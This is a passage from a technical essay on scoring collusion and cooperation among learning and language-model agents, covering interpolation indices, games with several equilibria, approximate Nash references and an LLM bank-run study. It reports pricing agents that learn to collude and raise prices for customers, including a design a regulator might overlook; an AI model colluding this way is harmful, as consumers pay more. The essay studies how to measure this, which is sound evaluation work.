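Reporting the gain and the gap separately is the simplest fix and should be routine. An index of −3.4 might alarm readers, but "a loss of 0.51, where the most to be gained was 0.15" would not. Separate figures also keep the information that the index loses when the gap is zero or negative. They don't help with the output of 4, because the firms' profit there is the same as the Nash profit.

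Adding a price index solves that problem and reveals the high price in the last row. It also works somewhat better when gaps are small, because as the goods become unrelated, the price gap shrinks roughly in proportion to *g*, but the profit gap shrinks in proportion to *g*². The price index that *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* uses on its own would catch both cases, but it wouldn't show that the firms gained nothing from their high prices, so the two indices work best together.

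An evaluator can also choose not to calculate an index when the gap is too small. If the references are exact, requiring the gap to be at least ten times the standard error of the observed profit keeps the standard error of the index at or below 0.1. With a standard error of 0.5, even the original market's gap of 4 is too small, and the evaluator would need about 56% more runs to meet the requirement.

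This rule should use a gap calculated before the experiment. If the evaluator estimates the gap from the data and reports a score only when the estimate is clearly above zero, the reported intervals can be far less reliable than their stated confidence level, as Franz warns. The rule also excludes every game in which the agents' interests coincide, although agents can fail badly in those games by not coordinating.

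*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) studies people who delegate decisions to AI agents, and it rescales each player's payoffs before comparing preferences. If a player's payoff is the same in every outcome, the paper defines the rescaled payoff as 0. An evaluator could also assign 0 when an interpolation index has a zero denominator, but Nash play would get the same score, so reporting "not applicable" is safer.

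Their measure of how well agents cooperate avoids division. Agents have a collective capability of δ if their welfare is at least a baseline plus δ times the gap between the best welfare and the welfare of the worst equilibrium. When that gap is zero, the condition is the same for every value of δ, so the measure is still undetermined.

Scaling between the worst and best totals gives a usable number whenever those totals differ, but the score depends on which outcome counts as best. In Sourbut and colleagues' example, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway and a beachfront road. If both take the motorway, each gets 3, and if both take the beachfront, each gets 0. If they split up, the car on the motorway gets 6 and the other gets 2. In equilibrium both take the motorway, for a total of 6. The best possible total is 8 and the worst is 0, so the equilibrium scores 0.75.

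Sourbut and colleagues' charts instead use an "ideal" welfare as the upper end, meaning the welfare if every player could get its favourite outcome at the same time. Here that is 6, so the equilibrium scores 0.50 and the best attainable outcome scores only 0.67. The charts also mark the best attainable welfare. Without that mark, a reader could mistake a conflict of interest for a failure to cooperate.

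The worst-to-best scale detects collusion poorly, but it works much better for agents that have little or nothing to gain by colluding. The firms with nearly unrelated goods score 0.99, which accurately reflects that they earned 1% less than the most they could have.

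## What does a score mean when a game has several equilibria?

An interpolation index needs a single Nash value to put at 0, but some games have several. In a stag hunt, two hunters each choose to hunt a stag or a hare. They catch the stag only if both hunt it.

| | B hunts stag | B hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **A hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

If both hunt stag, a hunter who switches drops from 4 to 3. If both hunt hare, a hunter who switches drops from 3 to 0. Both outcomes are therefore Nash equilibria, with total welfare of 8 and 6. (In a third equilibrium, each hunts stag with probability 3/4, and the expected total is again 6.)

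Suppose many pairs of agents each play this game once, and their totals average 7. With the worse equilibrium as the baseline, they score (7 − 6)/(8 − 6) = 0.5. The better equilibrium is also the social optimum, so with that as the baseline, the score is (7 − 8)/(8 − 8), which is undefined.

The average of 7 can also come from very different behaviour. In one group, half the pairs might hunt stag and half hare, so every pair coordinates but half of them reach the worse equilibrium. In another, 80% of pairs might hunt stag, while the two agents in each remaining pair choose differently and total only 3, so one pair in five fails to coordinate. An evaluator can tell the groups apart by counting how many pairs end in each cell of the table.

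### Patient sellers and the folk theorem

Repeating a game can create many more equilibria. In the Cournot market with a price of 12 − *Q*, suppose each firm plans to make 3 units, half the monopoly output, until either firm makes more, and then to make the Nash quantity of 4 units forever. Sticking to the plan earns a firm 18 per round. Its most profitable way to cheat is to make 4.5 units, which earns 20.25 once and 16 in every later round. If a firm values profit one round later at *δ* times profit now, sticking to the plan is at least as good as cheating when *δ* is at least 2.25/4.25, or about 0.53.

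The same kind of plan works for 3.5 units each, where Δ is 0.75, when *δ* is at least 0.27. When *δ* is at least 0.53, it works for every equal split of a total output between 6 and 8, so every Δ from 0 to 1 is the score of some equilibrium.

This is an instance of the folk theorem. Roughly, if players are patient enough and can see what the others have done, they can sustain any feasible average payoffs that give each player more than it could guarantee itself whatever the others did. In this market, a rival can drive the price to zero by making 12 units, so a firm can't guarantee itself any profit. Very patient firms could therefore sustain total profits near zero, where Δ is close to −8. Each would accept the low profits because the other would respond to any attempt to earn more by leaving it worse off.

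Punishment can be temporary. *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (Wang and Wu, 2026) constructs an equilibrium in which firms punish for a fixed number of rounds and then cooperate again. This is useful when firms see each other's output imperfectly and may start a punishment by accident. In the Cournot market, a firm that cheats gains 2.25 once and loses 2 in each round of punishment, so two rounds are enough to deter cheating if *δ* is at least 0.68.

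Δ = 0 therefore marks only the one-round equilibrium, which is one of many that patient firms could reach.

### The 101 equilibria of a three-price market

*Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (Eschenbaum and Meylahn, 2026) lists the equilibria for a small version of the market that Calvano and colleagues used, with a method that Meylahn published in 2025. Each of two firms can charge the Nash price, the monopoly price or the midpoint between them, and remembers only the previous round's two prices. A strategy gives a response to each of the nine possible pairs of prices, so each firm has 3⁹ = 19,683 strategies, and there are about 387 million pairs of strategies.

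Only 101 of these combinations are equilibria at some discount factor:

| Main long-run outcome | Δ | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge the Nash price | 0 | 28 |
| Both charge the midpoint | 0.70 | 48 |
| Both charge the monopoly price | 1 | 25 |

The 101 equilibria are pooled across discount factors, so a particular market may have far fewer. For the same reason, the shares in the table aren't probabilities. Nearly three quarters of the equilibria are collusive, but firms won't necessarily collude three quarters of the time.

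Of the 28 equilibria that score 0, 27 can sustain a high price. If both firms charged that price in the previous round, they keep charging it forever, but after any departure they go to the Nash price and stay there. These equilibria score 0 because Eschenbaum and Meylahn score each one by the outcome reached from the largest number of the nine starting points, which here is the Nash price. On average, 75% of the starting points lead to the main outcome in this class. The same two strategies would score 0.70 or 1 if play began at the high price, so an evaluator who starts every run from the same prices could miss the high-price outcome completely. In the remaining equilibrium, both firms charge the Nash price whatever happened before.

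Learning programs seem to rarely end up in such arrangements. Eschenbaum and Meylahn also trained pairs of Q-learning programs in a version with 15 prices and a discount factor of 0.95. When the programs charged high prices, their strategies almost always included a way to return to cooperation after a price cut. Over 500 runs, the average Δ was 0.65 and the lowest was 0.13. Always charging the Nash price is an equilibrium in that market too, but no run ended with competitive profits.

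### Four ways to choose a reference

When a game has several equilibria, an evaluator can report an interval, use a principle to choose one equilibrium, weight each equilibrium by how often learning reaches it, or leave equilibria out of the score. The table shows each approach applied to the stag hunters who averaged 7.

| Approach | Total that scores 0 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Interval from worst to best equilibrium | 6 or 8 | 0.5 or undefined |
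| Risk dominance | 6 | 0.5 |
| Weighting by one model of learning | 6.32 | 0.40 |
| Worst-to-best total | 3 | 0.80 |

The price of anarchy and the price of stability are the two ends of an interval. In the stag hunt they are 8/6, or 1.33, and 8/8, or 1. The observed group's ratio is 8/7, or 1.14, which lies between them. Reporting the totals is clearer because the index is undefined at one end. The agents averaged a total of 7, and the equilibria give totals of 6 and 8. An average below 6 would be informative, since no equilibrium of the one-round game has a total that low.

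The interval of equilibrium scores can be too wide to be useful. In the repeated Cournot market with very patient firms, it runs from nearly −8 to 1, so almost any result falls within it. The worst equilibrium may also be one that agents would hardly ever reach. Suppose two agents each send a job to one of two identical servers and want to avoid sharing. Using different servers is an equilibrium, but so is choosing at random, which makes them share a server half the time. If the evaluator measures the load on the busier server, the price of anarchy is 1.5, even though agents that learn from experience would probably soon settle on different servers.

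One way to choose among several equilibria is to apply a principle such as risk dominance. In a symmetric game with two players and two actions, the risk-dominant action is the one with the higher average payoff against an opponent who is equally likely to take either action. Against such an opponent, hunting stag earns 2 on average and hunting hare earns 3, so risk dominance selects the hare equilibrium. Selecting the equilibrium with the highest payoffs would instead give the stag equilibrium and leave the index undefined.

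The selected equilibrium can change abruptly. If a shared stag were worth 5.9 to each hunter, hare would still be risk-dominant, because half of 5.9 is less than 3. At 6.1, stag would be risk-dominant and the index would be undefined. An evaluator who selected equilibria by risk dominance across many games would be using the worse equilibrium in some and the better one in others. Sinishaw and colleagues' rule of always taking the symmetric equilibrium with the lowest welfare is more consistent, though it makes agents look better wherever that equilibrium is easy to avoid.

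In *Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games*, Panageas and Piliouras (2014) weight each equilibrium by the share of starting points from which learning leads to it. They use replicator dynamics, in which a player's probability of choosing an action grows when that action does better than the player's current average. They assume every combination of starting probabilities is equally likely. Dividing the best total by the weighted average gives what they call the average price of anarchy, which always lies between the price of stability and the price of anarchy.

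In their own stag hunt, a shared stag is worth 5 to each hunter, and two hare hunters get 2 each. Learning leads to hare from 73.6% of starting points and to stag from 26.4%. Applying their method to the stag hunt with payoffs of 4 and 3 gives about 84% for hare and 16% for stag. The weighted total is 0.84 × 6 + 0.16 × 8, or about 6.32, which produces the 0.40 in the table.

Panageas and Piliouras find that the average price of anarchy is low in some games. It is 1 when several agents each pick one of an equal number of identical servers, as in the example with two. They also study games in which two players get 1 each if both choose A, *w* each if both choose B, and nothing if their choices differ. In these games, the price of anarchy grows without limit as *w* increases, but the average price of anarchy never exceeds 1.21.

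That reassurance doesn't apply to stag hunts. Their stag hunt has the same learning dynamics as the game with *w* = 2, but hare, which takes the place of B, is the worse equilibrium. Its average price of anarchy is 1.79, about midway between 1 and the price of anarchy of 2.5.

The weights depend on where agents start, and language models don't start from random probabilities. If both hunters begin with more than a 3/4 chance of choosing stag, they always end up hunting stag. The weights also depend on how the agents learn. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) analyses a market where two Q-learning programs each choose between two prices. Some starting points lead to collusion if each program updates only its estimate for the price it just charged, but all starting points lead to the lower price if each program updates both estimates every round.

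Even the speed at which agents learn can affect which equilibrium they reach. *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* (Martucci, Meylahn and colleagues, 2026) studies a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which players remember whether both cooperated in the last round. For some payoffs and discount factors, the game has two equilibria, one where both players always defect and one where both cooperate if both did so in the last round. After each batch of rounds, an agent moves its estimates a fraction *α* of the way towards what it has just learned. Changing *α* doesn't change the two equilibria, but it does change the chance of reaching each. Slower updating can favour either one, depending on how much each player stands to lose by choosing the wrong action.

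Some learners don't settle in an equilibrium. *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) analyses Q-learning programs that can settle on non-equilibrium outcomes. *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (2026) considers programs that never stop exploring, so they keep moving between strategies. It measures the share of time they spend cooperating. An evaluator could use that share as a weight instead of the chance of ending up in each equilibrium.

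A weighted average makes a poor zero point for detecting collusion. Eschenbaum and Meylahn's Q-learning programs averaged 0.65 on the usual scale. If an evaluator moved the zero point to 0.65, a typical pair would score 0 while its customers paid far more than the Nash price. The weighted average is more useful as a forecast of what a particular kind of agent will do, reported next to a score with a fixed zero.

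A group's total can be scored on a scale from the game's lowest possible total, at 0, to its highest, at 1. In the stag hunt, the lowest total is 3, when only one hunter goes for the stag, and the highest is 8, so a group with a total of 7 scores (7 − 3)/(8 − 3) = 0.80. This method works without finding the equilibria or choosing between them. But 0.80 looks better than it is, because two agents that always hunt hare would score 0.60. Marking the equilibria on the scale, at 0.60 and 1, mostly fixes this when they are known.

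### A learning process that favours the worst-off player

Wang and Wu's theory, from October 2026, describes a learning process whose choice among equilibria can be worked out in advance. Play takes place in long blocks, and each block has the same steps:

1. Each player has a belief about how the others act in every situation, and plays a nearly best response to it throughout the block.
2. At the end of the block, the player may test the belief against what it observed. If the belief fails, the player draws a new one at random.
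3. If the belief passes, the player usually keeps it, but sometimes explores by drawing a new one anyway. The probability of this is ξ^f(V), where ξ is a number between 0 and 1, V is the discounted payoff the player expects, and f is an increasing function.

A player that expects a high payoff therefore explores less. Suppose ξ is 0.01 and the game has two equilibria. In the first, f(V) is 3 for one player and 1 for the other. In the second, it is 2 for both. After a passed test, a player whose f(V) is 1 explores 1% of the time, while a player whose f(V) is 2 explores 0.01% of the time. The first equilibrium breaks up about fifty times as often as the second, although the f(V) values add up to 4 in both.

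Wang and Wu prove that as ξ approaches zero, the players spend almost all blocks in approximate equilibria that maximise the lowest f(V) in the group. If f is the same for everyone, these are the best equilibria for the worst-off player. In the stag hunt, this process would select the stag equilibrium, because the worst-off hunter gets 4 there and 3 in the hare equilibrium. Risk dominance and replicator dynamics both favour the hare equilibrium.

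To apply the theory to repeated Cournot competition, they define a collusion index based on the firm that earns least:

Γ = (lowest average profit − lowest Nash profit) / (highest joint profit per firm − lowest Nash profit)

The profits are per round, with later rounds discounted. In the market with a price of 12 − *Q*, the lowest Nash profit is 16 and the highest joint profit per firm is 18. If each firm makes 3.5 units and earns 17.50, Γ is 0.75, the same as Δ. If they make 4 and 3 units instead, they earn 20 and 15. Δ is still 0.75, but Γ is −0.5 because one firm earns less than in the Nash equilibrium.

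Γ doesn't work as well when costs differ. In the earlier market with unit costs of 0 and 3, the firms earn 25 and 4 in the Nash equilibrium. At the joint maximum they earn 36 and 0, and Γ would be (0 − 4)/(18 − 4), or about −0.29. A score of 1 would require the firms to share the maximum profit equally, which they can't do in this market without side payments.

For Cournot markets, the theory shows that a longer shared memory never lowers the selected Γ, measured by firms' expected profits, if the learning settings stay the same. It also shows that if memory is long enough, firms are patient enough and they observe each other's output accurately enough, some learning settings give every long-run outcome a Γ above 0. If the firms are identical and some equal division of output maximises joint profit, Γ can get arbitrarily close to 1. Playing the one-round equilibrium forever is still an equilibrium,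 but the learning process doesn't select it.

Wang and Wu therefore describe collusion as inevitable under their conditions, which are demanding. Firms have to know the demand and cost functions, begin and end their blocks together, and restart the game many times to collect data. The result also applies to the limit where exploration almost disappears, where a group could take a very long time to leave a bad equilibrium. The proof covers one carefully designed process and is not evidence that commercial pricing software works this way.

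A rule that makes firms' software explore less when profits are good can lead it to maximise joint profit without anyone telling it to. A regulator might overlook this design choice because it sounds harmless. If one firm's software explores more than its rivals' at the same profit, the process also tends towards equilibria that pay that firm better.

### Runs and panics among language models

A bank run is structured much like a stag hunt, since depositors do well by staying if the others stay and do better by leaving if the others leave. Fu, Xu and Ren (2026), in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, tested seven language models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, in this situation and two related ones. In each run, copies of a single model played all the roles.

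- **Bank run:** Fifteen depositors decide in each of twelve rounds whether to withdraw. The bank pays from its cash first and then sells assets at a discount.
- **Debt rollover:** Eight lenders' loans to one borrower fall due at different times over seven rounds. Each lender can then demand payment or extend the loan for a round.
- **Crowdfunding:** Fifteen backers can each pledge one unit, and the project needs fourteen. Pledged money earns no interest until the project launches.

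The agents couldn't communicate in the baseline condition. Fu and colleagues compared it with three ways of making binding or semi-binding commitments. In two of these, the bank, borrower or founder could ask agents to commit, either with or without pay. In the third, the agents could form a coalition themselves. The table gives average welfare on the worst-to-best scale, with the number of successful runs out of 35 in brackets.

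| Condition | Bank run | Debt rollover | Crowdfunding |
|---|---|---|---|
| No commitments | 0.22 (8) | 0.17 (6) | 0.79 (27) |
| Paid commitments | 0.51 (19) | 0.51 (18) | 0.82 (34) |
| Unpaid agreements | 0.62 (25) | 0.63 (22) | 0.88 (30) |
| Coalitions | 0.74 (26) | 0.56 (20) | 0.92 (30) |

Without commitments, 77% of bank runs and 83% of debt rollovers ended in failure. Hardly any model scored near the bank-run average of 0.22. Four models lost the bank in all five trials and scored 0, while DeepSeek saved it every time and scored 1. DeepSeek then failed in all five debt rollovers, and Claude, which had lost the bank every time, succeeded in three of five. Five trials per model is a small sample, but these results give little support to the idea that some models are simply more prone to panic.

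Fu and colleagues don't calculate equilibria, so their scale takes extra work to interpret. In the bank run, a depositor who stays until the end gets 1.114 if the bank survives, compared with 1.000 for withdrawing. In a full run, a depositor who stayed would get about 0.72, by a rough calculation from the paper's parameters. A depositor therefore does best to match the others when they all stay or all withdraw, so both outcomes are equilibria. They also have the best and worst totals, so the scale happens to run from the bad equilibrium at 0 to the good one at 1.

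In crowdfunding, the group's total is lowest when everyone pledges and the project never launches, but that outcome isn't an equilibrium. If nobody else pledges, a backer does best to keep the money and earn interest, so it is an equilibrium for all fifteen backers to do that. The group then scores about 0.64. The baseline average of 0.79 is only about 40% of the way from that equilibrium to the best outcome.

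This also explains two odd results for Claude. In the baseline condition it never launched a project, yet it scored 0.63, about what agents would get by doing nothing. With paid commitments it launched all five projects but scored only 0.59. Judged by the number of projects launched, this is a large improvement, but the welfare score indicates that the group did no better than if it had kept its money.

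The commitments probably helped by changing agents' early expectations. When agents had committed more than 45% of the funds within three rounds, 82% of runs succeeded, compared with 37% when they had committed 10% or less. This is a correlation, and the commitment conditions also gave agents more timely information than the baseline did.

The failure rates depend heavily on the design. Fu and colleagues chose parameters that made both success and failure possible, so 77% isn't an estimate of how often real banks run by AI agents would fail. The instructions also reminded depositors that heavy withdrawals may indicate elevated risk, and this reminder could encourage a panic.

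A run could also start without any agent deciding to leave, because each depositor reported a probability of withdrawing and the simulation then drew the action at random. The bank fails once depositors have withdrawn about 8.5 of their 15 units. If every depositor reported a cautious 10% in every round, withdrawals would reach that level around round eight on average. This can't be the whole explanation, because the reported probabilities rose towards 53% as the baseline runs went on. But some of that rise may have been a response to earlier withdrawals drawn from low probabilities. Fu and colleagues mention a version in which agents choose their actions directly as a possible check, which would help separate the effect of the random draws from that of agents deciding to leave.

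## How far off can a score be when the reference equilibrium is approximate?

After choosing an equilibrium, an evaluator has to calculate its payoffs. In the Cournot market with a price of 12 − *Q*, a few lines of algebra give a Nash profit of exactly 32. Most realistic markets can't be solved this way, so a program has to search for the equilibrium, and its answer can be wrong for several reasons.

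The program may consider only a short list of choices. Suppose it allows each firm to make 3, 3.6, 4.2 or 4.8 units, so the true Nash output of 4 is missing. The restricted game then has an exact equilibrium in which both firms make 4.2, for a total profit of 30.24, and another in which one makes 3.6 and the other 4.2, for a total of 32.76. Both are legitimate references if the agents have to choose from the same list, but errors if the agents can choose any output.

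A search program also has to stop at some point, usually after improving a guess step by step until no player could gain more than a small amount ε by changing only its own strategy. The result is called an ε-equilibrium. Finally, the payoffs may come from a noisy simulation, in which case the program solves a slightly different game from the one the agents play.

Noise in the agents' own results shrinks with more runs, but an error in the reference doesn't. It affects every score in the study.

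### From the reference to the score

The effect on the interpolation index follows from its formula, I = (x − N)/(C − N). Differentiating with respect to each reference gives

∂I/∂N = −(C − x)/(C − N)² = −(1 − I)/(C − N)

∂I/∂C = −(x − N)/(C − N)² = −I/(C − N)

An error in the Nash reference N therefore matters less as the score approaches 1, and an error in the cooperative reference C matters less as the score approaches 0. In the Cournot market, C is 36 and the gap is 4. If N is slightly too high, the score falls by about a quarter of the error when the firms play Nash, but doesn't change when they act as a perfect cartel. The table shows the scores when the evaluator's N is anywhere from 31 to 33.

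| Firms' profit | N = 31 | N = 32 (correct) | N = 33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6.20 | −8 | −11 |
| 32 | 0.20 | 0 | −0.33 |
| 33 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 35 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 36 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An error of 3% in the Nash profit can make competitive firms look mildly collusive, or the reverse. It hardly changes the conclusion about firms that earn 35. A claim that agents did *not* collude therefore needs a more accurate Nash reference than a claim that they did. The error changes scores for price wars even more, but a score of −6.20 or −11 is clearly not collusion either way.

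If N is correct but C is set to 35 instead of 36, firms that earn 35 in total score 1 instead of 0.75. Estimates of C tend to be too low, while estimates of N can be too low or too high. C is the highest total profit available, so a program that has the correct payoffs but misses the best outcome underestimates C, which raises every positive score.

### A small ε and a large error

It is tempting to treat ε as the error in the reference, but it measures something else. *nash equilibrium for sparse games part deux* (2009) distinguishes strategies that are close to an exact equilibrium from strategies that leave each player little to gain by switching. Researchers usually mean the latter, partly because it is easier to check. The two can be very different, as in this game between two sellers:

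| | B prices high | B prices low |
|---|---|---|
| **A prices high** | 50, 50 | 0, 51 |
| **A prices low** | 51, 0 | 10, 10 |

Each seller does better by pricing low whatever the other does, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to price low, for a total of 20. But when both price high, neither can gain more than 1 by switching. A program that tolerates an ε of 1, or 2% of a seller's payoff, could accept this outcome and report a Nash total of 100. That is the highest possible total, so the reference gap would be zero. Agents with a total of 60 should score 0.5, but their score would be undefined.

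*Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the same point with a game in which an approximate equilibrium has very different payoffs from the only exact equilibrium. *A survey on algorithms for Nash equilibria in finite normal-form games* (2023) describes a stricter standard, the well-supported ε-equilibrium, in which every action a player ever uses must have a payoff within ε of the best action's. This standard wouldn't help here, because each seller uses only one action, and that action meets it.

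The Cournot market has no such trap, but its reference is still surprisingly loose. If each firm makes *d* units less than the Nash output of 4, a firm can gain only 2.25*d*² by switching to its best response, but total profit rises by about 8*d*. When *d* is small, *d*² is far smaller, so a tiny ε allows a much larger error in total profit. The table gives the range of total profit across all outcomes that meet each tolerance, and the scores that exact Nash play would get with N at either end of that range.

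| ε | Share of a firm's Nash profit | Possible Nash reference | Score of exact Nash play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.6% | 30.24 to 33.44 | 0.31 to −0.56 |
| 0.01 | 0.06% | 31.45 to 32.52 | 0.12 to −0.15 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0006% | 31.95 to 32.05 | 0.01 to −0.01 |

Making ε a hundred times smaller makes the error in the score only about ten times smaller. Restricting firms to outputs in steps of 0.6 has the same effect as the first row, because at the resulting equilibria a firm could gain up to 0.09 if it were free to choose any output.

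An approximate equilibrium causes much less error in public-goods games. In the street-lighting game, a household loses a net 70 cents for each euro it contributes. With an ε of 14 cents, no household can contribute more than 20 cents of its 20 euros, so the reference is off by at most 0.01 on the index. The error is smaller because a household's payoff falls steeply as soon as it leaves the equilibrium, while a Cournot firm's profit barely changes near its own.

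*Nash Equilibria in Perturbation-Stable Games* (Balcan and Braverman, 2017) studies games in which small changes to the payoffs don't move the equilibria far. An earlier version, *Nash Equilibria in Perturbation Resilient Games* (2010), lists variants of the public-goods game and matching pennies among its stable examples. It can be difficult to tell whether a large game is stable in this sense. *Inapproximability Results for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (2016) shows that it is computationally hard even to decide whether a two-player game has two ε-equilibria that are far apart.

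In a long game, an approximate equilibrium can be far from the exact one even when the tolerance per round is small. Suppose the two Cournot firms play 300 rounds and know it, so the exact equilibrium is the Nash output in every round. If they instead follow the earlier cartel plan, in which each makes 3 units until somebody makes more, a firm does best to cheat only in the final round, when nobody can punish it, and gains 2.25. That averages 0.0075 per round, so a program that tolerates a loss of 0.01 per round would accept a perfect cartel as its competitive reference. Roy Radner's *Collusive behavior in noncooperative epsilon-equilibria of oligopolies with long but finite lives*, reprinted in Daughety (2009), analyses this kind of collusion.

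### Why not compute the exact equilibrium?

An evaluator should compute the exact equilibrium for small games, but there may be no practical way to do so for large ones. Finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete even with two players, which means it is as hard as any problem in a class for which nobody knows a method that stays fast as the problem grows.

Letting simulated agents learn until they settle is not a reliable alternative. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022) proves that for a non-negligible set of games, no learning process of the kind it studies is guaranteed to end up at even an ε-equilibrium.

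Finding a particular equilibrium, such as the one with the highest welfare, can be harder still. Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Inapproximability for Welfare-Maximizing Autobidding Equilibria*, prove this for second-price auctions where programs bid for advertising space. Each program sets its bids by multiplying its advertiser's values by a single number. It tries to win as much value as possible without paying more in total than the ads are worth, or than a stricter target allows.

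Because the limit applies to total spending, a program can use a bargain on one item to overpay for another. Suppose an item is worth 100 euros to program A and nothing to any other program, so A wins it for free. A can then pay 100 euros for a second item that is worth 1 euro to A and 100 euros to program B. The total value is 101 euros, when it could have been 200. Earlier research had shown that every equilibrium achieves at least half of the best possible total value.

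Anagnostides and colleagues show that it is NP-hard to do reliably better than this guarantee. Most computer scientists believe no fast method can solve an NP-hard problem in every case. Finding an equilibrium within a factor of 2 − *c* of the best one is NP-hard for any constant *c* above zero. It is also NP-hard to decide whether any equilibrium reaches even 51% of the best possible welfare. For revenue, if that belief is right, no fast method can achieve any constant factor.

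In the markets used for the proof, finding *an* equilibrium is trivial, and all the difficulty comes from selecting a good one. An evaluator may therefore have no usable "best equilibrium" reference for a large advertising market. Bidding agents that achieve 75% of the best possible welfare did fairly badly if the best equilibrium achieves 100%, but almost matched the benchmark if it achieves 76%.

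These are worst-case results about markets that encode a difficult logical puzzle, and a real market may be much easier. If the auctioneer uses estimates of the bidders' values as minimum prices, the factor of 2 also falls to 2/(1 + *γ*), where *γ* runs from 0 for no information to 1 for perfect information.

### Payoffs estimated from a simulation

An evaluator who can run a market but has no formula for its payoffs can try every combination of strategies many times, average the payoffs, and solve the resulting estimated game. *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games* (Areyan Viqueira, Cousins and colleagues, 2019) works out what this guarantees.

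Suppose every estimated payoff is within η of the true payoff. No player can gain by switching strategies in a true equilibrium, but a player may appear to gain up to 2η in the estimated game, because the estimates may overstate the alternative's payoff by η and understate the equilibrium strategy's payoff by η. Every true equilibrium is therefore a 2η-equilibrium of the estimated game. By the same reasoning, every 2η-equilibrium of the estimated game is a 4η-equilibrium of the true game.

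An evaluator who lists all the 2η-equilibria of the estimated game will therefore include every true equilibrium. The list may also contain strategy profiles that are not true equilibria, but no player in these could gain more than 4η by switching strategies alone. Listing only the exact equilibria can miss true ones, because small changes in payoffs can add or remove equilibria.

The number of runs needed for each combination of strategies is at most

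m = c² ln(2K/p) / (2η²)

where c is the range over which a single payoff reading can vary, K is the number of payoffs to estimate, and p is the accepted chance of failure. Suppose the two Cournot firms can each make 3.0, 3.1 and so on up to 4.4 units. There are 15 × 15 = 225 combinations and 450 payoffs. If readings vary over a range of 10 and the evaluator wants η = 0.1 with 95% confidence, the formula gives about 49,000 runs per combination, or 11 million in total. Halving η would take four times as many.

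Even 11 million runs don't give a guarantee tight enough to be useful for detecting collusion. An exact equilibrium of the estimated game is only guaranteed to be a 0.2-equilibrium of the true one, which allows both firms to make 3.7 units or both to make 4.3. The Nash reference could therefore be as high as 34.04 or as low as 29.24, and exact Nash play could score anywhere from −1.04 to 0.41. These extremes would require a very unlucky combination of errors, and Areyan Viqueria and colleagues found in their experiments that estimates were accurate more often than the theory predicts.

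Smarter sampling reduces the number of runs needed. *Computational and Data Requirements for Learning Generic Properties of Simulation-Based Games* (Cousins, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that stops testing a combination once its payoffs are accurate enough, which saves the most runs when only a few combinations are very noisy. *Regret Pruning for Learning Equilibria in Simulation-Based Games* (Mishra, Cousins and Greenwald, 2022) presents a method that also drops combinations unlikely to matter for finding equilibria, and in some cases it needed up to 50% fewer runs. The paper also gives a counterexample to an earlier version of this shortcut. That version's guarantee covered exact equilibria of the estimated game but not the approximate ones that a search program usually returns.

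Cousins and colleagues also asked which other properties of a game an evaluator can learn this way. One is regret, the most that a player could gain by switching strategy. If each payoff is off by at most η, each regret is off by at most 2η, and the average payoff by at most η.

Welfare measures that give extra weight to the worst-off player can be less reliable. Suppose welfare is the square root of the product of two players' payoffs. If the payoffs are 1 and 0, welfare is 0. If both payoff estimates are 0.01 too high, estimated welfare is about 0.10, so the error in welfare is about ten times the error in either payoff. More data improves the estimate, but slowly when a payoff is near zero.

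The problem extends to any mean with an exponent of at least 0 but less than 1, including the generalised mean with γ = 0.5 that combines individual collusion scores. Scores of 0 and 0.2 combine to 0.05, but if the first score should have been 0.01, the correct result is about 0.075, a difference of 0.025. An ordinary average would have changed by only 0.005.

The price of anarchy is worse, because no estimator is guaranteed to converge on it. In the stag hunt where two stag hunters get 4 each and hare hunters get 3, the price of anarchy depends on what a lone stag hunter gets. If that payoff is also 3, both hunting hare is an equilibrium, and the price of anarchy is 8/6, or 1.33. If it is 3.001, each does better to hunt stag whatever the other does, and the price of anarchy is 1. A tiny error in the estimated payoffs can therefore switch the answer between 1.33 and 1, however many runs the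 evaluator makes.

More accurate payoffs can remove false equilibria gradually or all at once, depending on the game. In randomly generated games where one player's gain is the other's loss, Cousins and colleagues found that false equilibria disappeared steadily as the tolerance fell. In two other types of game, reducing the tolerance made no difference until it fell below a certain threshold, when all the false equilibria disappeared.

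### Airline seats and a moving zero

Friedrich, Pásztor and Ramponi had to compute both ends of their scale numerically in *Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets*. Their model resembles a market in which two airlines sell tickets for the same route. Each airline has 8,800 seats to sell over 20 periods, an average of 440 per period. In each period, 1,000 potential customers choose one of the airlines or buy nothing, according to the demand formula from the standard test market. The airlines can see both previous prices and how many seats remain.

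A seat limit changes the competitive price, because an airline gains nothing by attracting customers it can't carry. It also invalidates the usual formulas. The researchers' program finds the Nash prices by holding one airline's 20 prices fixed, searching for the other's best 20, swapping the roles, and repeating until the prices stop changing. It finds the monopoly prices by maximising the airlines' combined profit. The search can get stuck on prices that are better than any nearby but not the best overall, so the researchers started it from several points.

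The program returned a constant Nash price of 1.693 and a monopoly price of 1.925. Without the seat limit, the Nash price would be about 1.47.

The agents were pairs of learning programs, either DQN or PPO. DQN is a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network instead of a table, and PPO adjusts its pricing rule directly. After training, the average collusion index was 0.43 for the PPO pairs and 0.23 for the DQN pairs.

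The reported Nash price doesn't quite fit the demand formula. If both airlines charge 1.693, each sells about 436 of its 440 seats per period. One of them could cut its price to 1.689, fill the remaining seats and earn about 0.3% more. Under the formula, the equilibrium price is about 1.675, where each sells exactly 440 seats. The table shows how the scores would change with the Nash reference, assuming both airlines in a pair earn the same.

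| Nash reference | Price | Profit per airline per period | PPO | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As reported | 1.693 | 302 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Recalculated | 1.675 | 297 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Without the seat limit | 1.47 | 223 | 0.82 | 0.76 |

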